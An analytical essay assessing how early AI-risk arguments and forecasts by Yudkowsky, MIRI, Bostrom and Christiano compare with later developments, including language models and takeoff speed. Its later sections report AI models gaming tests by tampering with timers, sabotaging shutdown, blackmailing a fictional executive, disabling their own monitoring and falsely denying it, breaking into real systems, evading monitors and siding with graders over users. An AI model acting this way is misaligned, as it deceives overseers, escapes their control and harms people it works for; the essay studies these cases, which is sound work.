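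Two of the forecasts failed outright. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010", with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he expected his own team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Unlike the deadline in his earlier plan, this was a forecast. As late as 2005 he seems to have thought that a very small team of brilliant programmers could build such an AI.

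Garfinkel chose these examples because they reflected badly on Yudkowsky, and he admitted that a complete survey would be more favorable. He thought this was fair because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. The examples show that Yudkowsky made large, confident errors, but not how often. They are enough to support Garfinkel's modest conclusion that Yudkowsky's record is mixed.

Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and he later disowned everything he had written before 2003. Garfinkel replied that twenty isn't that young, and that the old belief closely resembled Yudkowsky's current one, since in both cases he assigned very high odds to imminent doom from a new technology. Garfinkel also read the disavowal as an apology for overlooking the danger of AI, not for forecasting badly. Yudkowsky was nearly thirty when he debated Hanson, so youth cannot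 explain his mistake about compute.

Richard Ngo objected on different grounds. He argued that hardly anyone else could have a list like this because hardly anyone else had made big claims about the subject so early, and that a mixed record is "the price of entry" in a new field. He thought the number of people who had since moved toward Yudkowsky's views was much better evidence. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but denied that this made his probability estimates unusually reliable.

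Ngo doubted that the exact probabilities mattered much. He said that if Yudkowsky's were double what they should be, this would rarely change whether a grant was worth making. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave the counterexample of work to prevent pandemics that could end humanity. Such work saves the future only if AI doesn't destroy it anyway. A 50% chance of doom from AI halves the value of the work, while a 99.99% chance divides it by 10,000. Someone's originality may be a good reason to read their arguments, but Shah's example shows that adopting their probabilities could lead people to greatly undervalue other work if those probabilities are overconfident.

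### What Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks in 2008

Yudkowsky's writing on neural networks is harder to score because he never gave a probability that they would succeed. In a 2008 post, he retold their history. The perceptron of 1957 could learn to sort examples into two groups only if a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, could separate them. Researchers overcame this limit by using several layers and backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. Yudkowsky found the idea ridiculously simple in hindsight, was amazed that it had taken 17 years, and said it worked well on many problems.

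Yudkowsky objected mostly to how neural networks were marketed. Enthusiasts presented them as a rebellion against logic and argued that since logical AI had failed, their method must succeed. He observed that neural networks had also failed to produce real AI for thirty years, though he added that nothing in particular followed from this. He was much more certain that traditional logical AI would not produce general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the Moon.

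Yudkowsky was harsher in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), a post that appears in the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate book. It lists five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence: running the best available neural network on a supercomputer as powerful as a brain, waiting for the internet to become intelligent, typing in a huge number of common-sense facts, copying a brain, and replaying evolution. Yudkowsky granted that copying a brain or replaying evolution would eventually work. He did not say this of neural networks, and when somebody asked whether he was using them, he answered, "I think emphatically not."

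Critics take this as a prediction that neural networks would fail. They also cite a post in which Yudkowsky wrote that an artificial network resembles a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. *Failure By Affective Analogy* gives their reading some support. In it, he wrote that if you know your AI design will work, "then it might work," which makes understanding a condition for building any AI, not only a safe one.

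The writer Gwern Branwen, an early advocate of scaling, disagrees with these critics. He says Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work, but mainly objected that nobody could see what they were doing or, as a result, make them safe enough to trust with great power. Gwern thinks Yudkowsky got the timing wrong, as almost everyone did. In 2008 even the most enthusiastic researchers had little to show beyond programs that could read handwritten digits.

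The posts support this only in part. When an acquaintance praised neural networks for solving problems in ways nobody understood, Yudkowsky replied that not knowing how your AI works is bad, and that for all you knew it might "go out and slaughter orphans". He did not deny that the networks solved problems. But in his post on their history, he called a neural network more analyzable than a logical program, because more of its thinking happens on the chip, where people can look at it. This makes it less likely that opacity was his main objection.

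Other defenders suggest that he may have expected neural networks to succeed but kept quiet to avoid pointing people toward a dangerous technology. One critic answered that he could have published a hash, a short code computed from a hidden text, and revealed the text years later to prove what he had predicted. Without such proof, there is no reason to credit him with a secret forecast.

Someone who had learned about AI from these posts would have been very surprised that the best systems of 2023 were large neural networks whose own developers could not explain them. Yudkowsky thought that people who lacked insight had little reason to expect success, though he did not call it impossible. Hanson warned him in the comments not to overrate insight, because some systems are just a mass of details. In a later discussion of *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a reader objected, correctly, that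 machine learning already produced methods that beat the alternatives even though nobody understood them.

Yudkowsky has since admitted a related mistake. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said he had not expected stacking more Transformer layers to lead all the way to general intelligence, and that GPT-4 had gone past the point he thought this approach would reach. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. These expectations dated from years after 2008, so the admission doesn't settle what he believed in 2008, but it does show that he continued to underestimate what people could achieve with networks they didn't understand.

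### Forecasters who came closer

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power without waiting for a theory of intelligence. He compared the retina with programs that do a similar job, such as detecting edges and motion, and scaled the result up to the whole brain. By the late 1990s his estimate was about 100 trillion instructions per second, which he expected cheap computers to reach in the 2020s. Graphics cards have reached that speed. Gwern rates his forecasts as pretty good but thinks Moravec neglected training, expected too much progress in robotics and tended to give dates that were too early. Neglecting training is a serious omission because it takes so much compute.

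Gwern thinks almost everyone failed to foresee when deep learning would take off, and the only exception he makes is Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind. In 2011 Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI, and the mean of his forecast was 2028. Whether AI has reached human level is still disputed in December 2026, but his dates look far more plausible than they did in 2011. Legg based them partly on the growth of computing power. He was also enthusiastic about new discoveries in neuroscience, but Gwern thinks this part of his reasoning failed because the Transformer owes very little to the brain.

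Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, thought progress would come from a "big blob of compute", and that view has held up well. But in 2013, by Gwern's account, Amodei seemed to expect neural networks with no particular goals, which people could easily confine to answering questions by looking up facts and reasoning over them transparently. When Gwern criticized this in 2023, another commenter asked whether chatbots didn't more or less fit that description, since they mostly just answered questions. The defense was weak even then, because a language model doesn't look up its answers in a database, and it is weaker now that companies sell models as agents.

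Gwern recognized earlier than most that scaling was working, as Yudkowsky has acknowledged. But Gwern counts himself among those who got the timing wrong in 2008.

### Which risk arguments depended on the route

The institute's original reason for hurrying depended on nanotechnology arriving by about 2010, and it failed when that forecast did. Arguments that AI itself is dangerous need closer examination. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, includes the premise that a seed superintelligence could take control of any resources on Earth, including humans. It also includes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence does not determine its ultimate goals, and instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival.

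Orthogonality and instrumental convergence do not depend on how people build an AI, so the success of neural networks neither refutes nor confirms them.

The claim about power is more vulnerable to criticism, because it is most plausible if one AI gets far ahead very quickly. Garfinkel considers sudden takeoff arguably the central premise of the classic arguments. Writers who made those arguments often tried to establish it first and built the rest on it. Sudden takeoff was easy to imagine with a seed AI, an ordinary program on an ordinary computer that could rewrite itself in minutes without anyone outside noticing. Today's developers need enormous data centers, and a major improvement often takes a long training run. An AI might still speed up this work dramatically, but that claim needs a separate argument. Garfinkel accepts that there may be strong arguments for AI risk that don't need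 a fast takeoff, but he denies that the classic arguments were among them.

Critics have attacked another argument for reasons unrelated to the route AI development took. It rests on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that an agent whose preferences obey certain rules of consistency chooses as if it were maximizing the average value of some numerical score. In 2016 Yudkowsky used an argument of this kind as a foundation for his introduction to AI risk. Shah objected that one can invent a score to fit any behavior, so the theorem doesn't show that a capable AI will pursue goals in a dangerous way. Garfinkel finds this objection convincing and notes that people now seldom use the argument.

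The shift to deep learning has strengthened the argument that opaque AI systems are dangerous. In 2008, Yudkowsky described a "nightmare scenario" in which many powerful AI techniques were public and could produce unfriendly AI, but nobody could use them to build a safe one without redoing thirty years of research. He gave neural networks as an example of an opaque technique. Bostrom disliked the neuromorphic route for much the same reason. Both men had hoped for an AI whose builders could prove how it would behave, and nobody knows how to do this for a network with billions of learned parameters. Developers mostly rely on testing instead, and Yudkowsky had already argued in the debate book that testing was not enough to guarantee an AI's values.

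## Whether early AI risk writing failed to foresee large language models

Critics often say that language models surprised Yudkowsky and his colleagues. This can mean that the group expected machines to become fluent much later, exaggerated how hard it is to tell a machine what people value, or warned of dangerous behavior that never appeared. They were clearly wrong about when machines would become fluent, but the other two criticisms are harder to judge. Most of the disputed texts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked with Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger.

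### Fluent machines came early

In 2010 a LessWrong commenter could imagine that a machine might someday understand an English sentence, but found a superintelligence controlling Earth's destiny too far-fetched. Another commenter replied that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder" than understanding a sentence in English. The second commenter wrote that someone sixty years earlier might have believed a computer could play a legal game of chess but not that it could beat grandmasters, and that computers had crossed that gap in a few decades. Yudkowsky called the line about English well said and wrote that he would have to try to remember it.

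Critics now cite his approval as a prediction that machines would master language only just before superintelligence, but it is weak evidence. The chess comparison suggests a gap of decades, and GPT-3 is only six years old. "Understanding" is also a strong word. When one commenter objected that people could once have said the same about chess, another replied that understanding a sentence takes a much deeper model than playing a game. Whether language models understand anything in that sense is disputed.

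Bensinger's admission is much better evidence. By 2023 he had written that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for example before it could match humans in general science. He said this had changed some of their ideas about AI. Yudkowsky also wrote that they had not expected GPT-4. He added that nobody else had either, and that the path to superintelligence is harder to predict than where it ends.

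This excuse is partly fair. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a LessWrong post about such oversights, concedes that expecting anyone to single out today's kind of language model before GPT-2 appeared in 2019 would have been asking a lot. But it argues that people could have foreseen something like ChatGPT after seeing GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Failing to foresee the path AI would take also mattered because people prepare for the path they expect. Early discussions of AI risk spent a lot of effort on "boxing", the question of whether a superhuman AI could escape from a sealed computer and reach the internet. Companies instead connected their models to the internet themselves, in order to sell them. The risk researcher Kaj Sotala replied to the post that he had always considered this a likely scenario. A 2015 paper he wrote with Roman Yampolskiy and his 2018 book chapter both describe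 the financial incentive to deploy ever more capable systems. One reader answered that he had bought the book but never noticed the chapter. At least one risk writer therefore did better than MIRI on this point, but few people paid attention to his work.

### The burning building and the cauldron

The second charge concerns two stories. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person owns an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so the owner marks the mother on a scanner and enters a rule that makes a reset less likely the farther she is from the center of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air, which satisfies the rule by moving her away from the center.

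The owner could add that the building must not explode, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. People can keep adding exceptions forever, because they care about her life, her health and her state of mind, and they can't know in advance which of these the next plan will threaten. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains "an entire human morality".

Soares told the other story in a 2017 talk at Google, which MIRI published on its website as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the workshop. Soares imagined the broom as a program that looks for actions with a high expected score, where a full cauldron scores 1 and an empty one scores 0. Mickey's real preferences would also subtract 10 points if the workshop flooded and a million if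 someone died, add 0.2 if the result was funny, and include everything else he cares about.

The second problem, besides the missing terms, is that the broom maximizes its *expected* score. Even if it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it gains a little by fetching another bucket in case there is a leak, and its score includes no penalty for doing so. A goal that looks modest therefore becomes open-ended. Soares thought this was a fairly realistic picture of what a generally intelligent system would do with such a program.

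To see what these stories imply about language models, it helps to separate three conditions: the AI knows what people value, people have a usable statement of those values, and the AI pursues them. Any of these can fail while the others hold. Value specification is the problem of getting the usable statement. A con artist, for example, may know what would be good for his victims. If he also answered honestly whenever they asked him whether a plan was good for them, they could use his knowledge to make decisions, but he still might not want what is good for them.

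### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, who studies AI forecasting, thinks language models have made value specification much easier than MIRI said it would be. This is narrower than the claim that MIRI thought AI would fail to understand people, which he denies at the outset of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023).

His first premise is that MIRI considered value specification difficult in itself, apart from the difficulty of making an AI pursue the values. He supports this with good quotations. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In the 2017 talk, Soares said the critical work was in designing a process that learns values and in correctly connecting the AI's search for actions to the result. Yudkowsky also said more than once that the complexity of human values was a reason to expect alignment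 to be hard.

Barnett also argues that the standard was ordinary human judgment. Yudkowsky had written that a message of finite length could describe all the judgments "you would make" about the burning building. Barnett's point is that any normal person can make those judgments, so a specification should not need to contain an ideal philosopher's conclusions.

For the third premise, Barnett observed that GPT-4 usually does what people mean rather than what they literally ask for, and that it answers moral questions about as sensibly as an average person. People can also ask it whether an outcome is good and read the reply, which they could not do with an AI that did not reveal its knowledge.

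Barnett concluded that developers would soon be able to use such a model as an adequate "human value function" by describing an outcome and asking the model to judge it. This would not make any AI care about the judgment. But he argued that one of the two problems would be much closer to a solution than MIRI had led people to expect, so MIRI should consider alignment somewhat easier than before. He offered to bet against anyone who doubted that AI would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as humans do.

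His factual premise has aged well. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* judges that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. A participant in *Dialogue*, an exchange about whether "good" is a concept that minds naturally converge on, goes further, claiming that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, models went from mirroring human values to grasping what goodness is. He thinks the most efficient way to make a machine good at strategy involves teaching it nearly all human concepts, including moral ones. That would be good news if true, but skill at moral reasoning doesn't show that a model will act on its conclusions.

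### MIRI's replies

Yudkowsky replied that at no time since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human would approve of. He distinguished between getting something into an AI's predictions and getting it into its preferences, and said that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. In his view, the complexity of values matters because a complicated target is harder to put into an AI's preferences than a simple one. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which such a machine might well use but which should not make anyone more hopeful about perpetual motion.

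In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* complaining that people misrepresent it. He pointed out, correctly, that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI, and said he would have used one if he had wanted to show what AIs can't do. But the essay classifies the pump as a kind of genie and discusses what more intelligent genies would do. At least one longtime reader found it implausible for him to deny that the essay was a parable about AI.

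Soares said that Barnett had misunderstood his past arguments. He said he had always thought that aiming an AI at any chosen target was more than 80% of the problem and that choosing the target was the rest. He recalled predicting, in a conversation in late 2021 or early 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. As one reader noted, GPT-3 had already been out for more than a year by then, so the prediction is weak evidence of what he expected in 2016.

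Different versions of the abstract for Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* support different sides. An early version warns that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor", which is Barnett's point. The version Soares quoted in his defense warns that a machine smart enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. The 2017 talk also offers support to both sides. In a note to it, Soares called it hopeless to write down by hand everything people value, but plausible that someone could build a system that learned the concept. Someone who had read that note would have been surprised only by when a system with GPT-4's moral judgment arrived.

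Bensinger, who had worked on MIRI's main accounts of the cauldron story, defended it by saying that nobody there had been asking when a neural network would manage to fill a bucket. He said the story illustrated a gap in theory, since no one could write a simple formal description of an optimizer that fills one cauldron and then stops. MIRI hoped some mathematician would find this annoying enough to solve. A critic replied that MIRI had repeatedly claimed nobody knew how to make a general AI do mundane tasks safely. The critic added that GPT-4 was roughly a general AI.

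A more useful part of the argument was about what one could do with a machine that answers moral questions. One of Barnett's opponents remarked that a short program can also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up what is good, which nobody thinks solves alignment. Another commenter answered that the stranger would be too slow and would know nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system and share all its information. I think that reply rebuts the comparison with a phone call, but it assumes that the rest of the system would act on the model's answers.

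Defenders of MIRI doubt that training will give an AI the right goals, for a reason unrelated to language. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will fail at chemistry, so training tends to correct those beliefs. But an AI with the wrong goals may do equally well at everything its trainers measure. For example, an AI that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and knew that its trainers wanted something else, could do what they wanted until it no longer had to. Critics replied that trainers choose what to reward and can therefore penalize bad conduct as reliably as errors in chemistry, which is true of conduct that the trainers can see and judge.

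Another commenter explained why greater understanding might not help. The better a model's picture of the world, the fewer words it takes to point to anything in it, whether that is human welfare or a wrong goal such as the approval of whoever grades the answers. Greater understanding therefore helps only if it makes the right goal easier to point to relative to the wrong goals that would produce the same behavior in training.

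### Two meanings of "human values"

One reader who had worked through the whole exchange thought the two sides were using the same phrase to mean different things. Barnett means what people say when asked what they value or what they would do. MIRI often means what people would value after a very long process of learning and reflection, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 could supply the first, but the second might require moral discoveries as hard as new scientific discoveries, which were well beyond GPT-4.

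This explains why Soares was unmoved by good answers to dilemmas. He thought the hard part was finding a concept that stays good when a very powerful optimizer pursues it as hard as it can, and he did not believe ordinary people could state one directly either. He did not expect one of the coming models, if trained only on writing from before 1990, to invent anything like coherent extrapolated volition when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He acknowledged that this would test the relevant ability only indirectly.

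Barnett had a good answer, because Yudkowsky recommended first building a limited AI to perform a specific task, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. Ordinary judgment about side effects should help a lot with such a task. But Yudkowsky had written that aiming for a limited AI might reduce the problem only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", and he had counted describing the task safely among the difficulties. He had also said that when he called alignment hard, he meant it was hard to get an AI that doesn't kill everyone, not a perfect one.

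Barnett is therefore partly right about the history. MIRI did present value specification as a serious problem, and its members now describe it as a smaller part of their old view than a reader in 2016 would have thought. But much of the surprise comes from when machines became fluent in language. If that had happened only just before superintelligence, people would have had to specify human values without help from a safe, weak system that could explain them. Such systems do exist, and developers already use language models to judge other models' answers during training. This is close to what Barnett proposed, and it partly tests Soares's worry about what happens when a system is optimized against such a judge.

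### The behavior they predicted

In the 2017 talk, Soares rejected the idea that an AI would rebel or spontaneously develop a hunger for power. In his example, the problem is that the broom does exactly what its program tells it to do. If the broom is smart enough to realize that being switched off would lower its expected score, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. Soares said a capable system might copy itself to the internet or trick its programmers into thinking it was safer than it was.

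He also showed why an off switch is hard to design. Suppose the best plan for filling the cauldron has an expected score of 0.9, and being suspended scores 1. The broom would then score higher by being suspended, so it might press the button itself. The designers could subtract 0.1 from the score for suspension, so that the broom does equally well either way and has no reason to press the button or to stop anyone else from pressing it. But the broom would also have no reason to keep the button working, so it would approve an update that deletes the button as unused code.

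Bostrom's 2014 book describes a related danger, the "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI with bad goals would behave well because it expected people to correct it if it misbehaved, then stop once it was strong enough to get away with it. Together these texts predict that AI systems that are good at modeling their surroundings will exploit badly stated goals, deceive people, resist correction and behave better when they think someone is watching. None of the texts gives a date for this.

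For a while the evidence favored the critics. In 2023 one commenter argued that GPT-4 was smart enough to know what being shut down would mean but too dumb to hide a real desire to avoid it, so if it had such a desire, people would already have seen some incompetent attempts to take over. This was a good argument because it used the absence of bad behavior as evidence and so did not depend on trusting the model.

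El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, extended the case to November 2025 and found no sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that nobody can fix, all of which he considered necessary for catastrophe. He argued that the known faults of language models are ordinary engineering problems. In his account, models state falsehoods confidently because they complete patterns from incomplete data, and their flattery of users looks more like excessive deference than ambition. He concluded that sixty years without any of the required phenomena should make people more skeptical.

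No intelligence explosion has happened, which is some evidence against people who expected one by now. The absence of lethal misalignment is much weaker evidence, since under the theory it would come only with far more capable systems. El Louadi's list also leaves out the milder behavior that the early texts predicted would appear before then. Researchers had produced examples of all four kinds by the time his paper appeared.

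### What models did in tests

The clearest examples concern badly stated goals. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described several in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster, the model in some cases tampered with the timer so that the program appeared fast. METR then asked it ten times whether this was what the user had wanted, and it answered no every time. The model could identify what the user wanted but had done something else. One case doesn't settle the argument between Barnett and MIRI, but this is the kind of case MIRI had in mind.

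Evidence of resistance to correction is more ambiguous. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of math problems and warned them that the computer would soon shut down. One model, o3, sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 runs when Palisade told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment and found that the sabotage stopped when the instructions made clear that shutting down mattered more than finishing the problems. This suggests that the sabotage came from unclear instructions more than from a drive for self-preservation. Palisade later reported that some models, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to.

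Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment on deception and self-protection in which models were put in charge of email at fictional companies. The models learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair, and many threatened to expose him. Anthropic had written the scenario to leave almost no other way out, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers might predict where the plot was going. These are serious reasons not to take the high rates of blackmail at face value.

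But another result from the same study is harder to reconcile with the objection. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it wrote that it was a test. A model that was just playing along with a story should not have blackmailed so much less often when it noticed the story was one. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the model itself judged whether the situation was real, and whatever made it seem real may also have made blackmail more likely.

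### What agents did at work

In 2026, evidence also came from outside the laboratory. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent broke into an Australian government health data portal, according to Information Age (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). In two others, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the system monitoring them, according to ABC News (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). One of those agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish their work, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

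These agents resemble Soares's indifferent broom, which lets somebody delete its off switch, more than a machine that tries to get rid of the switch itself. They can end up without oversight even if they don't value being free of it. The false denial fits this comparison less well, though models also make false statements about their work when nothing is at stake.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. These incidents have a different innocent explanation, which is that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic didn't think this fully excused the behavior. It judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and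 pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

The models showed plenty of the recklessness that the cauldron story predicts, but little sign of a long-term plan. LeCun's explanation for the Hugging Face incident, a badly designed sandbox, also applies to the Anthropic cases. It explains how the models got out, but not why they carried on once there were signs that the systems were real.

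People may also miss some of what AI agents do. In October 2026, METR reported that it and Redwood Research had found several ways for agents inside OpenAI to avoid the company's monitoring as it stood that July. A short list of known incidents is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior than it seems.

Models are also getting better at recognizing tests. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute had told the models to escape, so this finding shows ability,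 not inclination. But the 2023 argument from the absence of incompetent attempts depended on models being unable to hide what they were doing, so each such result weakens it.

### Telling the explanations apart

Almost everyone now agrees that models sometimes misbehave in ways the early texts described, but people disagree about the cause. Each explanation leads to different expectations.

Suppose an agent repairing a server switches off a program that monitors it. According to the early theory, the agent may have goals of its own that oversight would obstruct. It may also have learned in training that only finishing the task counts, or it may be imitating the rogue computers in its training data. Researchers could give it another repair in which the monitor isn't in the way, or one in which switching off the monitor makes the repair fail. An agent that was merely too eager to finish would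 leave the monitor alone in both cases. If the agent switched it off anyway, gave up its reward to do so, and did the same in unrelated jobs, that would be strong evidence for the early theory. If it did so only when the situation resembled science fiction, imitation would be the better explanation. Researchers could also test whether clearer instructions change the behavior, and the DeepMind result counts in favor of confusion or eagerness.

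All these experiments assume that the model can't tell it is being tested. If models behave well in tests they recognize and badly elsewhere, researchers need evidence from real work or from inside the network. The early theory is also at some risk of becoming impossible to refute, because its defenders can interpret any good behavior as pretense. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance how to distinguish a well-behaved model from one that is pretending.

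Another rival to the early theory holds that the danger is real but will come from a kind of AI other than language models. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that language models get most of their competence by imitating people, while a future "brain-like" AI would get all of it from reinforcement learning. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* applies this argument to the observation that humans and language models mostly aren't ruthless. On this view, we can learn very little about brain-like AI from today's fairly decent chatbots, and Barnett's evidence would not apply to it.

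If this view is right, more reinforcement learning should make language models less like the people they imitate and more intent on whatever earns reward. People can check this now, because developers have been adding more of it. Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested versions of o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

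This is also the clearest evidence so far that training with a judge can teach a model to please the judge, which is what Soares feared. But this behavior is far from a plan to take over the world. The goal of getting a good grade on the present task doesn't obviously extend to what happens next year, and the early theory depends on goals that do.

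## Gradual or sudden progress: the Christiano–Yudkowsky dispute against the record

How much time people will have to study such behavior in weak models depends on how gradually AI gets stronger. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in online chats in September 2021, starting from Christiano's 2018 post on takeoff.

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff was whether world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year. He also expected it to double over eight years before it first doubled in two. Doubling in eight years takes annual growth of 9%, doubling in four takes 19%, doubling in two takes 41%, and doubling in one takes 100%. Suppose output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 45% in successive years and then doubles in the fifth. This takeoff counts as slow because output had already reached 2.3 times its original size before the fifth year, though people living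 through it would find it very fast. If output instead grows by 3% a year for four years and then doubles in the fifth, the takeoff counts as fast because output had grown by only 13% before that year.

In Yudkowsky's main scenario, economic growth stays at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", with neither the ramp nor the measured jump. He thought regulation would keep half-finished AI out of most of the economy. For example, he said people could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time went to bureaucracy. An AI that planned to seize power would also have a reason to hide its abilities until it could win, so its owners might see little change beforehand.

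### How a smooth curve can surprise people

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI will come first, but he did not accept that this version will already change the world. Similarly, an hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, their uranium pile almost worked but produced hardly any power. He said that after any takeoff, somebody would be able to find earlier systems and claim that they had led up to it.

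*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year, though nobody can measure it well. Its makers publish a paper in a minor journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society the year it goes from 66 to 200. A historian who later found the right scale would see the same steady growth in both years.

Yudkowsky's example from nature was the human brain. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so an easy improvement could go unused for millions of years. He argued that AI companies want useful systems and would not overlook such an improvement for long.

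They also disagreed about Go. Programs improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) per year from 1980 to 2015, and then DeepMind's programs leapt past the best humans. Christiano first put the leap at five or six years ahead of the trend, then corrected this to about ten, which he agreed was a lot bigger. But he argued that few people had worked on Go before DeepMind did, and that jumps become rarer as a field attracts more money. Yudkowsky distrusted the unit because someone could have searched in hindsight for a scale that made the leap look predictable. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before the leap.

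The history of technology partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. AI Impacts looked for sudden progress in 38 technological trends and found ten clear jumps, each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. But it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its findings don't show how common jumps are.

### What each view implied for the years before superintelligence

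Christiano complained in the chats that Yudkowsky seemed to have no short-term predictions that set AI apart from other technologies, so Yudkowsky's column below is partly reconstructed from his examples.

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Mediocre AI already earns a lot | AI that is not quite complete earns little |
| Investment | Grows along with the returns, as in other industries | Can arrive late, after one exciting result |
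| Coding ability | Improves fairly smoothly | May leap when a system crosses a threshold |
| Sudden jumps | Rare, and rarer as the field grows | Always possible, even if a later graph looks smooth |
| World output | Speeds up visibly before the end | Stays on trend until the end |

AI revenue supports Christiano's view. Yudkowsky compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations, which he called economically almost worthless. Models still make plenty of mistakes, but customers pay for them. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, put the annualized revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at over $2.5 billion.

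Investment favors Christiano even more clearly. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a company's board decides to "go all in" and spends $100 million on scaling. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion between them in 2026, much of it on data centers, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Yudkowsky meant the example only to show what could happen, so it is not a failed forecast, but someone who took it as typical would have been very surprised by spending on this scale.

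Coding ability has improved faster than before, without an obvious break. METR measures it by how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR previously estimated that this time doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's revised figures for 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The AI Futures Project estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

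This measure is becoming less useful. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what task length would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite length would. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

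The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, is better for detecting jumps. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* then reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and ahead of the earlier trend. That five-point lead equals a little over four months of progress at the earlier rate, far less than the jumps AI Impacts counted. Epoch AI introduced the index in 2025, before these models existed, so nobody could have chosen the scale to make them look predictable. A combined score could still hide an important leap in one ability.

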